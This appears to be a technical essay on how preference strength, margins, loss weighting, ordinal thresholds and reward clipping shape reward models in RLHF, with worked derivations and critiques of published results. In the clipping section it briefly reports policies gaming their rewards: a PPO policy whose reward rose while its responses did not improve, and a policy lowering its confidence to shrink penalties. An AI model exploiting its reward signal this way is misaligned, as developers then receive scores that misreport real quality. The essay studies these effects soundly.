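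The margin changed the distribution of rewards more visibly than it changed accuracy. On the test set, the models trained with margins gave more extreme scores that split into two clusters, and the larger margin made the split more pronounced. Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, can be sensitive to such shifts, and recommended work on calibrating rewards.

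The warning applied only to PPO, the last part of Meta's pipeline. Up to the fourth version of the chat model, Meta trained only on the winners of best-of-n sampling, so the sizes of the rewards didn't matter. They do matter in PPO, because if the rewards form two clusters, a policy gains much more by moving a response from the lower cluster to the upper one than by improving a response already in the upper one. Meta whitened the rewards before PPO, which cancels a uniform stretch but cannot merge two clusters.

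An outside test found similar gains. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data on nearly the same four-level scale. Adding margins raised accuracy from 60.77% to 61.68% on the dataset's own test set, and from 64.26% to 65.56% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded. They call the improvement substantial, which seems generous. Their baseline was also weak: a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model reached 71.68% on the same test set, so the result may not carry over to stronger models. (Their main proposal is to let the reward model estimate the margins itself.)

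### What a margin asserts about preference strength

Accuracy measures only whether the right response got the higher reward. To see what a margin does to the size of the difference, suppose again that many people compare the same two responses and a share p choose the first. Suppose also that everyone gives the same strength label, whichever response they choose, so every label carries the margin m. The average loss is

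L(Δ) = −p·log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p)·log σ(−Δ − m).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

p·σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p)·σ(m + Δ).

Substituting u = exp(Δ) and M = exp(m) turns this into a quadratic equation, (1 − p)u² − (2p − 1)Mu − p = 0, whose positive root gives Δ = log u. With m = 0, the root is p/(1 − p), the ordinary Bradley-Terry answer. For a large margin and a clear majority, Δ is close to m + log((2p − 1)/(1 − p)), so raising the margin raises the reward difference by almost the same amount.

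| Share choosing the first response | Δ with no margin | Δ with m = 1 | Δ with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 7.58 |

A margin of 3, chosen by the designer, accounts for more than half of the reward difference between two responses when 90% of people prefer one of them, and for nearly seven-eighths when 55% do. The margin also changes the policy. If the starting policy gives the two responses equal probability and β is 1, the best policy gives the response that 55% of people prefer 55% of the time without a margin and 83% of the time with a margin of 3.

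The strength of these people's feelings doesn't justify the larger numbers, because they feel strongly in opposite directions. If "significantly better" is worth 3 to everyone who says it, a 55–45 split gives an average lead of 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 3 = 0.3, and a 90–10 split gives 2.4. The margin loss gives 1.55 and 5.08. It turns the strength of individual feelings into a lead for the majority, and it overstates that lead by the largest proportion where people are most divided.

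The result is more reasonable when the two sides use different labels. Suppose that 60% of people find the first response negligibly better and 40% find the second significantly better. Under the large schedule, the optimal reward difference is Δ ≈ −0.48, so the second response scores higher because the minority's preference is stronger. Without margins, the first response would be ahead by 0.41. This is the only case in which the margin changes the order that an ideal reward model would learn. When the rewards are equal, the gradient from each label has size σ(m), which is 0.5 for a margin of zero and can never exceed 1. A strong label therefore has at most twice the effect of a negligible one, and a minority of less than a third cannot outweigh a majority that finds the difference negligible, whatever margin the designer picks.

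When everyone uses the same label, by contrast, m does not change which response is favored. The accuracy gains in the ablation may therefore come less from modeling preference strength better than from the extra weight that clear, reliable pairs get in training.

A margin m can be interpreted as a threshold on the reward difference an annotator perceives. If the perceived difference is the true difference Δ plus logistic noise, σ(Δ − m) is the probability that it exceeds m. A label such as "significantly better" could then mean that the perceived difference is above 3. These thresholds would depend on how annotators use the labels, so a developer should estimate them from how often each label occurs, as some later methods do. Meta instead chose its values by hand and considered test accuracy when deciding which schedule to keep.

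Like the ordinary Bradley-Terry result, this derivation needs repeated labels or groups of similar pairs. For single pairs that the network can memorize, the margin only shifts the reward gap at which the gradient becomes small.

### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin because the improvements from it diminished as the data grew, but gives no figures.

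The explanation is plausible because a network can learn rates of agreement more accurately from more comparisons, so the labels should help less. The distortion remains, however much data a developer collects, because m stays in the equation for the optimum. More data brings the trained model closer to the inflated values in the table above.

Touvron and colleagues report that the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels in Llama 2's preference data rose dramatically from batch to batch, while the share of "significantly better" labels fell. The models had improved, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. Later batches were also far larger. The first held 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, and the final four made up 55% of the total. Since near-ties get a margin of zero, the margin applied to a shrinking share of the data.

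The ablation gives a rough estimate of how much a larger share of near-ties could reduce the margin's measured benefit. The large margin changed accuracy by +1.6, +0.6, +0.7 and −0.2 points from the strongest label to the weakest. If each label made up a quarter of the test pairs, the average gain would be about 0.7 points. If near-ties made up 70% and the other labels 10% each, it would be about 0.15. The gain would appear to vanish even though the margin worked as well as before for each label. For the small margin, however, the same shift would reduce the gain only from 0.7 to about 0.6, so near-ties can explain at most part of the drop.

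For Llama 3, Meta still asked annotators for four levels of preference strength, with "marginally better" as the lowest, but it trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". Under Llama 2's small schedule, those pairs would have had margins of 1 and 2/3. Margins that close together convey little about relative strength and mostly widen all the reward differences by similar amounts. The filter alone may have made the margin redundant, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't separate the filter's effect from that of the extra data.

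Meta still used preference strength after it dropped the margin, but in a cruder form. Its filter discards comparisons with the bottom two labels and weights the rest equally. If annotators always call a small improvement "slightly better", it has no influence on the reward model, even if they notice it on thousands of prompts.

Llama 3's training also depended less on accurate reward differences. Meta used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses, then trained the policy with DPO. Meta found that DPO needed less computation than PPO and produced models that followed instructions better. Meta did compare rewards across prompts in one case, when it cleaned its training data and counted examples in the top quarter of reward scores as high quality. It also filtered the data using a Llama model's quality ratings, because these often disagreed with the reward model's scores.

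### Optional in libraries, uncommon in recipes

Open training libraries still offer the margin, but it is usually switched off. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* for TRL, a widely used post-training library, explains in 2026 how to add a margin column to a dataset, using the small Llama 2 schedule as its example. An older page of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* had a separate section on margins. The newer guide, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, gives only the plain Bradley-Terry loss and uses "margin" for a training statistic, the average gap between chosen and rejected rewards. Its first example trains on a version of the UltraFeedback dataset in which the original ratings have been reduced to chosen and rejected.

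Swift, another open library, includes the margin m in its reward model's loss but sets it to zero unless the dataset supplies a value, according to its *RLHF* guide. EasyDeL also lists a minimum score difference as an option. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* describes support only for Bradley-Terry reward models.

These libraries also implement SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and uses a different kind of margin. SimPO requires every chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by the same fixed amount, which is 1.375 in TRL's example settings and 1 by default in Swift. Because the amount is the same for every pair, it doesn't reflect which preferences are stronger.

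Most developers still discard the strength labels, and the availability of an option is weak evidence that anyone uses it. In his textbook, Lambert explains the margin using responses rated from 1 to 5. If the chosen response has a 5 and the rejected one a 2, the margin is 3. This subtraction makes one point on the rating scale equal to one unit of log-odds, which isn't based on anything the annotators reported.

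## HelpSteer: three ways to use "slightly better" and "much better"

Meta chose its margins by hand and tried only two sets. NVIDIA later published HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset with similar graded labels, and used it to compare the margin with two other ways of using preference strength. Other researchers have since tried to learn the distances between grades from the labels.

### What the labels mean and which ones survive

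In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a whole-number scale from −3 ("response 1 is much better") to 3 ("response 2 is much better"). The scale had no zero, so annotators had to choose the better response unless they judged both too bad to compare.

The instructions tell annotators to choose "slightly better" when equally correct responses have minor differences in clarity or formatting, and "much better" when one response is correct and the other is not. The labels can therefore distinguish a spelling fix, which scores 1, from a corrected drug dose, which scores 3, even if everyone agrees which response is better in both cases. But the scale stops at 3, so a comparison in which one response gave a lethal dose would score the same as NVIDIA's own example of "much better", where the worse response used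 a capital letter instead of the requested lower-case one and got some facts about respiration wrong.

For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three votes closest to one another and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three votes spanned more than two points, then the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the last.

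This rise does not show that the annotators were reliable, because the procedure selects votes that agree with one another. In every pair that survives, the three selected votes all favor the same response. Votes of −1 and 2 are already three points apart, so the only opposing votes that can pass the spread limit are −1 and 1. Any mix of three such votes averages −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, so the pair is removed. The procedure sometimes creates this unanimity by discarding votes. If five people vote −1, −1, −1, 2 and 3, it keeps the three identical votes and records a slight preference for response 1, although the five votes average 0.4 in favor of response 2.

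The filter removes much of the evidence about weak preferences. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 suggest a weak preference for response 1, and the Bradley-Terry model would give it a lead of log 2, or 0.69, but the filter discards this pair. The pairs that remain under "slightly better" are small improvements where none of the three votes goes the other way. The reward model is never trained on the contested pairs that would have kept some of its reward differences close to zero.

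Part of the filtering helped. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with widely spread votes, their model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. When they also used all the votes, it fell to 92.3%. They did not report a run that put back the pairs whose votes averaged zero.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, tested the effect of ties on two small reward models, using labels simulated by a larger one. Replacing a quarter of the 32,768 training pairs with ties barely changed RewardBench accuracy, from 76.6% to 76.7% for one model and from 83.2% to 84.9% for the other. The loss on held-out pairs, measured against the larger model's probabilities, fell much further, from 1.04 to 0.33 and from 6.48 to 0.60. The model with a loss of 6.48 ranked 94% of those pairs correctly, so some of its reward differences must have been far too large.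 Ties seem to greatly affect the size of reward differences while having little effect on how responses are ranked.

### Four reward models on one benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models in four ways. The plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), ignores the grade. The margin loss subtracts m from Δ, with m equal to 1, 2 or 3. Scaled Bradley-Terry, which they introduced, moves m outside the logarithm:

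−m·log σ(Δ).

Their regression model is trained on ratings of individual responses instead of comparisons. Annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4 before comparing the two, and the model learns to predict these ratings by minimizing the squared error. The team also trained versions of the three comparison models that started from the finished regression model.

| Training loss | RewardBench, trained from scratch | RewardBench, started from the regression model |
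|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |

After further adjustment of its weights, the best model reached 94.1 and led a leaderboard of more than 140 models in October 2024. Reward models have since passed 97 on the same test. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses the preference strength they record.

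The differences behind this conclusion are small. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so a score near 92 has a standard error of about half a point. The team also chose learning rates and training checkpoints partly by their RewardBench scores. The plain and margin losses tied overall, but the margin model scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. Like any accuracy score, RewardBench does not measure the size of the reward differences.

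Wang and colleagues also built the three comparison losses into DPO. They said the scaled version did best, but its lead on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was much smaller than the uncertainty of almost three points either way. The plain version scored 52.8, the margin version 52.6 and the scaled version 52.9.

NVIDIA kept graded labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a larger and more varied dataset. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests. NVIDIA also kept the scaled loss for a reward model released in May 2025, according to *Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B Reward* (2025), a page from the hosting company Featherless.

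### Strong preferences as extra votes

Scaling the loss by m has the same effect as counting a vote m times. Suppose two annotators find response A slightly better and one finds response B much better. Without scaling, A has two votes out of three, so its lead is Δ = log 2 = 0.69. With scaling, the loss is

L(Δ) = −2·log σ(Δ) − 3·log σ(−Δ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(Δ) = 2/5, so Δ = log(2/3) ≈ −0.41 and B scores higher. In general, Δ = log(W_A/W_B), where W_A and W_B are the total weights of the votes for A and B.

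Only the ratios between the weights affect this result. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, one "much better" vote cancels exactly three opposing "slightly better" votes, so a minority voting "much better" can outweigh a majority voting "slightly better" if it makes up more than a quarter of the voters. Using these weights also assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's.

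The weights in the scaled loss cancel if everyone uses the same label. A 60–40 split gives a reward difference of 0.41 whether all the voters chose "slightly better" or all chose "much better". The scaled loss avoids the inflated leads that a margin produces, but it loses the information about strength in the labels. If equal majorities prefer the correct spelling and the correct dose, both improvements get the same reward difference, even though every annotator marked the spelling 1 and the dose 3.

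NVIDIA's data never require weighing votes within a pair this way. The filter drops a pair with votes of 1, 1 and −3 because they span four points, and each remaining pair has a single averaged label. The scaled loss therefore only changes how much each pair counts, so a pair with weight 3 acts like three copies of itself.

The weights can still matter when the network treats different pairs alike. Suppose that each of 1,000 pairs has one concise response and one careful response. Annotators call the concise one slightly better in 600 pairs and the careful one much better in 400. If the network cannot distinguish these pairs, the weighted loss puts the careful response ahead by log((3 × 400)/600), or 0.69, while the plain loss would put the concise one ahead by 0.41.

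Wang and colleagues offer another reason for the scaled loss. Annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so giving the slight ones less weight reduces the effect of wrong labels. This is a sensible reason to weight the data, but it concerns label reliability, and a reward model could become more accurate this way without learning anything about how much people care.

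Other developers have chosen steeper weights. According to *INF Outcome Reward Model*, the Hugging Face model card for the open reward model INF-ORM, its developers had GPT-4o grade the difference between the chosen and rejected answers in an existing dataset. They gave the three grades weights of 1, 3 and 10. If these weights applied to votes on a single pair, just over 9% of voters finding one response much better could outvote everyone else finding the other slightly better. The grades are also GPT-4o's estimates of preference strength rather than human ratings.

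### Scoring one response at a time

A regression model trained on squared error minimizes its loss by predicting the average rating of each response. The reward difference between two responses is then the difference between their average ratings, which can't exceed 4 even if everyone agrees. This avoids infinite rewards, but it assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4.

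Ratings, unlike comparisons, also give every prompt the same zero point. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for picking good training examples from different prompts. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the chosen response as the rejected one.

In the HelpSteer2 data, the difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlates at 0.90 with the preference label. The same annotators gave the ratings and then the preference in a single sitting, which makes the high correlation less impressive. Ratings also miss small differences. In 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one response.

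*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines ratings with comparisons. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, read from the probabilities that a language model assigns to those digits. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is

P = Σ_s p_c(s)·Σ_{t<s} p_r(t),

where p_c and p_r are the rating probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Training raises P, and the final reward is the average rating.

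P depends only on which rating is higher, so if the model is certain of its ratings, 5 and 4 fit a comparison as well as 9 and 1. The size of the gap matters only when the model averages the ratings, and the comparisons don't determine how large it should be. The researchers address this with absolute quality labels, which steer bad responses towards 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. On their role-play test, with mixed training data, the average score was 66.3 for plain Bradley-Terry, 67.9 with a margin, 68.1 for the rating model and 70.2 for the rating model with quality labels. Most of the advantage over the margin loss therefore came from the extra labels.

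### Reading a label as a share of votes

Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. This probability, called a soft label, replaces the vote share p in the Bradley-Terry loss, so a single "slightly better" label sets a target reward difference of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a version with four grades set to 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which correspond to reward differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. With soft labels, the loss rises when the reward difference goes above its target, whereas under the plain, margin and scaled losses, a larger difference always lowers the loss for a single label.

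The method relies on an assumption that Liu and colleagues call the wisdom of the crowd. Individual annotators may misjudge how many people would agree with them, but the average of their estimates must equal the true share. If it does, soft labels estimate the same quantity as ordinary votes with less random variation, and both lead to the same ideal reward model. Soft labels add nothing to the Bradley-Terry model's account of strength, and they remove the distinction that NVIDIA's guidelines made between the spelling fix and the corrected dose, since nearly everyone would prefer the corrected response in both cases.

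Less variation can still help a good deal. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% on RewardBench when trained on two-way labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. A 2-billion-parameter model improved from 82.4% with two-way labels to 85.8% with either three or five levels. The simulated annotators were designed to meet the wisdom-of-the-crowd condition, so the experiment could not show whether real annotators do.

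### Learning where "slightly better" ends

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, loss weights and soft labels all use numbers a developer has to invent. They instead use ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered answers such as survey ratings, and learn the boundaries between grades from the data.

The method assumes that an annotator perceives the reward difference Δ plus some logistic noise, and reports the grade of the interval where the result falls. In the symmetric version, three thresholds 0 < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ and their negatives divide the line into seven intervals. A tie lies between −ζ₁ and ζ₁, "slightly better" between ζ₁ and ζ₂, "better" between ζ₂ and ζ₃, and "much better" above ζ₃. The probability of "better", for example, is

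σ(ζ₃ − Δ) − σ(ζ₂ − Δ).

If the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the true difference is 2, the model predicts that 27% of annotators will say "much better", 35% "better" and 20% "slightly better", and that the other 18% will call it a tie or prefer the other response. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's label. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together. Each threshold equals the one below it plus a positive amount, which keeps them in order.

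The loss for a "slightly better" label now penalizes a reward difference Δ that is either too small or too large. It is lowest when Δ is halfway between ζ₁ and ζ₂, which is 1 in the example. For a "better" label, the loss is lowest at 2.25. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss still pushes Δ up without limit, and the method can't distinguish a serious error from a catastrophic one.

The thresholds can grow without limit too. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in the correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. With thresholds at 1 and 2 and a reward difference of 1.5, the correct label has a probability of 24% and the loss is 1.41. Multiplying everything by 10 raises the probability to 99% and cuts the loss to 0.01. The loss falls because the noise stays fixed at one unit, which becomes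 negligible as the rewards and thresholds grow.

To stop this growth, they add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. The developer also chooses λ, which helps set the unit of reward. Because the penalty uses squares, it pulls hardest on the outermost thresholds, which may bring the top grades closer together than the labels alone would. The data therefore only partly determine the spacing of the grades.

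### How much the learned thresholds gain

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the method with margins, scaled losses and soft labels on two HelpSteer datasets, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks. The symmetric ordinal model averaged 71.1% across these 12 setups, against 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for the margin and 66.8% for soft labels.

At least one of the simpler methods beat it in five of the 12 setups. The margin won on RM-Bench with Llama trained on HelpSteer2 and with Mistral trained on HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, the scaled loss won with Mistral on both datasets, and soft labels won with Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2, by 3.9 points. Each result comes from a single random seed, so its average lead of about two points is encouraging but not decisive.

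Afsharrad and colleagues examined the errors of Llama trained on HelpSteer2, the setup in which the ordinal model had its largest lead on RewardBench. A plain Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, and the ordinal model 282. The average error, measured as how much more reward the rejected response received than the preferred one, fell from 3.827 to 0.501. They describe this 87% drop as a dramatic improvement in error severity.

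The 87% reduction in average error depends on the units of the rewards, although the fall from 433 to 282 does not. The penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards within a few points of zero, while the Bradley-Terry model has no comparable constraint. When Afsharrad and colleagues set λ to zero, the ordinal model's rewards grew without limit as well. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry rewards by 7.6 would reduce that model's average error to 0.501 without changing any rankings. The largest errors also suggest a difference in scale, since they were about 20 for the Bradley-Terry model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, roughly five times the average error in both cases.

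Both models nominally measure reward in units of the annotators' noise, so the larger errors show that the Bradley-Terry model was overconfident. But dividing its rewards by a constant, or using a larger β, could correct that. To compare the severity of the errors fairly, the researchers would need to divide each model's errors by the typical size of its correct reward differences.

They also tested whether the models could predict the grade itself. For the three simpler methods, they froze the trained reward model and then fitted thresholds to it. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The margin model did best of the simpler methods on both measures, with 16.1% and 48.7%.

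This comparison puts the simpler methods at an avoidable disadvantage. Their thresholds came from the same pairs used to train the reward models, where reward differences are likely to be larger than on new pairs. The margin model came within one level on 77.8% of the training pairs but was much less accurate on new ones. If the test set has the same mix of labels as NVIDIA's data before NVIDIA dropped the zero averages, always guessing "tie" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55%, better than any of the simpler methods. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would show how much those models had learned about preference strength. The ordinal model beats the constant guess, which is good evidence that it learned something about strength.

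In a last test, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every training label up or down one level, where the scale allowed. RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, almost the same as the 84.3% with clean labels. They conclude that the thresholds compensate for systematic errors by annotators. But this did not test systematic error, because shifts in random directions largely cancel out over similar pairs. The thresholds could adjust if all annotators overstated every preference, but a single set of thresholds could not correct for annotators overstating only their preferences about poems. A small improvement to a poem would then earn as much reward as a larger improvement elsewhere.

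## Clipping and saturating rewards, from Atari games to chatbots

Clipping, one of the oldest ways to adjust rewards before a policy trains on them, replaces every reward beyond a limit with the limit. A saturating function has a similar effect but flattens out gradually as rewards grow. Both discard information about strong preferences, sometimes on purpose. The practice began with video games, where the rewards were points and nobody had to estimate their value.

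### Counting rewards in Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), from DeepMind, describes an agent that learned seven Atari games from screen pixels. Its neural network estimated how much future reward each move would bring, and the reward was the change in the game's score. Across the 57 games in the usual benchmark, the highest possible scores run from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Because scores vary so much between games, DeepMind replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This clipping limited the size of the training errors, which made it easier to use one learning rate for several games. The researchers warned that clipping could hurt performance because it removed the difference between large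 and small rewards.

Judged on real scores, the agent still set new records in six of the seven games and beat an expert human in three. DeepMind's better-known 2015 version clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect on whole-number scores.

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. By their figures, a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. After clipping, both are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer a ghost to a pellet.

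Their alternative, Pop-Art, rescales what the network has to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the predicted totals' targets, Y, and trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ. Whenever these statistics change, Pop-Art also adjusts the weights w and the offset b of the network's last layer:

w_new = (σ/σ_new)·w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

This correction leaves the network's predictions in real points unchanged, so a 1,600-point ghost is still worth 64 pellets and the agent still maximizes the real score.

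As expected from the rewards, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, while the clipped agent pursued them no more than pellets. The table gives average scores for some of the games with the largest changes.

| Game | Random play | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
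| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to short-sightedness, since both agents looked only about a dozen seconds ahead. In Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent scored below random play, which suggests that it never learned the game, so the result is little evidence about the value of large rewards.

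Over all 57 games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32, and the median difference was close to zero. Clipping survived because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains, counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. An engineer who clips a reward model's scores has no similar reason to expect that frequent small improvements will add up to what people want.

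Engineers still need some way to control the size of rewards. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games. With Pop-Art, the agent's median score was 110% of human performance when rewards were clipped and 101% when they were not. Without Pop-Art, it was about 60% with clipping and nearly zero without clipping. Later agents mostly used a method that *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls target compression, in which the network learns a squashed version of the values it predicts while the rewards stay unclipped.

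Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can determine whether training works. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied every reward in a simple game called Catch by 1,000, and an ordinary agent's score fell from 0.993 to 0.002. With Pop-Art, the agent scored 0.996. Dividing the rewards by 1,000 instead left both agents close to random play.

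### What a limit assumes

Clipping is not a positive affine transformation, so it can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the clipping limit is 5, and one policy earns 5 for certain while another has an even chance of earning 50 or 0. On the original scale, the second policy is better because its expected reward is 25. After clipping, its expected reward is only 2.5, so the first policy ranks higher.

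Clipping rewards at 5 assumes that a reward above 5 matters no more than a reward of 5. If a response earns R > 5 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its expected clipped reward is 5p, which is below 5 whenever p is below 1, however large R is. A policy trained on these rewards would therefore choose a certain reward of 5 over a 99% chance of a million.

A lower limit can do more harm. With a floor of −5, a reward of −50 is recorded as −5. An even chance of −50 or 0 then has an expected reward of −2.5 instead of −25, which makes it look better than a certain −5. If −50 stands for a dangerous medical answer and −5 for an unhelpful one, risking the dangerous answer has a higher expected clipped reward than giving the unhelpful one.

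The KL penalty doesn't restore the information lost by clipping. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the clipped reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If rewards are clipped at 5, two responses with original rewards of 5 and 50 both get the factor exp(5/β), so their relative odds are the same as before training.

Unlike game scores, reward model scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, because Bradley-Terry training does not determine it. A fixed limit therefore affects some prompts more than others for no good reason. If every response to one prompt scores between 6 and 9, a limit of 5 makes them all equal. An equally valid reward model could score the same responses between −1 and 2, and the limit would then have no effect.

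### Clipping scores in RLHF

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested clipping when researchers were still struggling to make RLHF stable. Zheng, Dou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with PPO. With the basic version of PPO, rewards kept rising, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had settled into a narrow pattern of longer responses, and its rewards had developed a long tail.

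Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did not help, and training followed much the same course as before. Subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and then clipping worked better:

r′ = clip((r − mean)/(standard deviation), −δ, δ).

Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later in training, though Zheng and colleagues caution that higher rewards did not mean better responses. With δ = 0.3, training was stable for a while, but its metrics were still drifting upwards, and they expected it to collapse eventually. If the rewards followed a normal distribution, this limit would replace 76% of them with −0.3 or 0.3, so the policy would learn little more than whether each response was above or below average. A limit of 3 would change only 0.3% of the rewards.

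Clipping the advantages had similar effects, but combining several kinds of clipping could cause conflicts. Zheng and colleagues recommended a loose limit on rewards together with other constraints, and found that a KL penalty helped more in long runs. Their final recipe normalized and clipped rewards using past means and variances, then added the penalty. In English, human judges preferred its harmlessness responses to the starting model's by 62% to 5%, and the rest were ties. This comparison tested the whole recipe, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. The clipping tests tracked reward, KL divergence, response length and how predictable the text was. They show which settings kept training stable, but they did not measure which preferences the policy lost.

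Sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalizes the advantages and clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to the range 0.8 to 1.2. The clipping limits the incentive to change the policy in one update, but a better response can still have a larger advantage. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) measures the mean and standard deviation of the starting model's rewards once, before training, and uses them to normalize rewards throughout. This normalization passes the affine test because every prompt gets the same multiplier.

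Developers have more reason to control the scale of reward-model scores when they add them to rewards with fixed limits. *FLOORA* (2026), a language model for architectural design, combines a reward model's score with automatic checks scored from 0 to 1. Without normalization, the reward model's score grew much larger than the check scores, and the designs did substantially worse on geometry and function.

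Results from other tests of clipping conflict because the rewards behave differently. A limit seems most useful when the policy can influence the scale of its own reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the limits for a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The model solved 57% with limits of ±1, 52% with limits of ±10 and 58% with none, showing no clear trend. In *ConfClip* (2025), where rewards depend on the model's confidence in its answer, removing the clip made training collapse within a few steps, probably because the policy could shrink its penalty for a wrong answer by becoming less confident.

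### Saturation derived from a goal

All these limits are engineering choices. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a saturating function from a definition of what training should achieve. Under this definition, a response is good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is its reward and r_ref is the reference's.

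Suppose the aim is to keep the starting policy but favor responses in proportion to their probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))^(1/β).

When β is 1, this is the starting policy conditioned on the response being good, by Bayes' rule. The best policy under a KL penalty has the form π_ref(y|x)·exp(u/β), where u is the reward used in training. The two match if

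u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

u rises almost one for one with r when r is far below the reference, and levels off at zero when r is far above it. Raising r from 5 below the reference to the reference adds 4.31 to u, raising it another 5 adds only 0.69, and raising it from 5 to 50 above the reference adds less than 0.01. Measured in r, the first two increases are equal and the third is nine times as large as either.

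Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the original rewards multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies them by only 1.01. They argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses. They did not test this judgment about preference strength on people. It is plausible for two polished emails, but less so if the rarer failure is dangerous.

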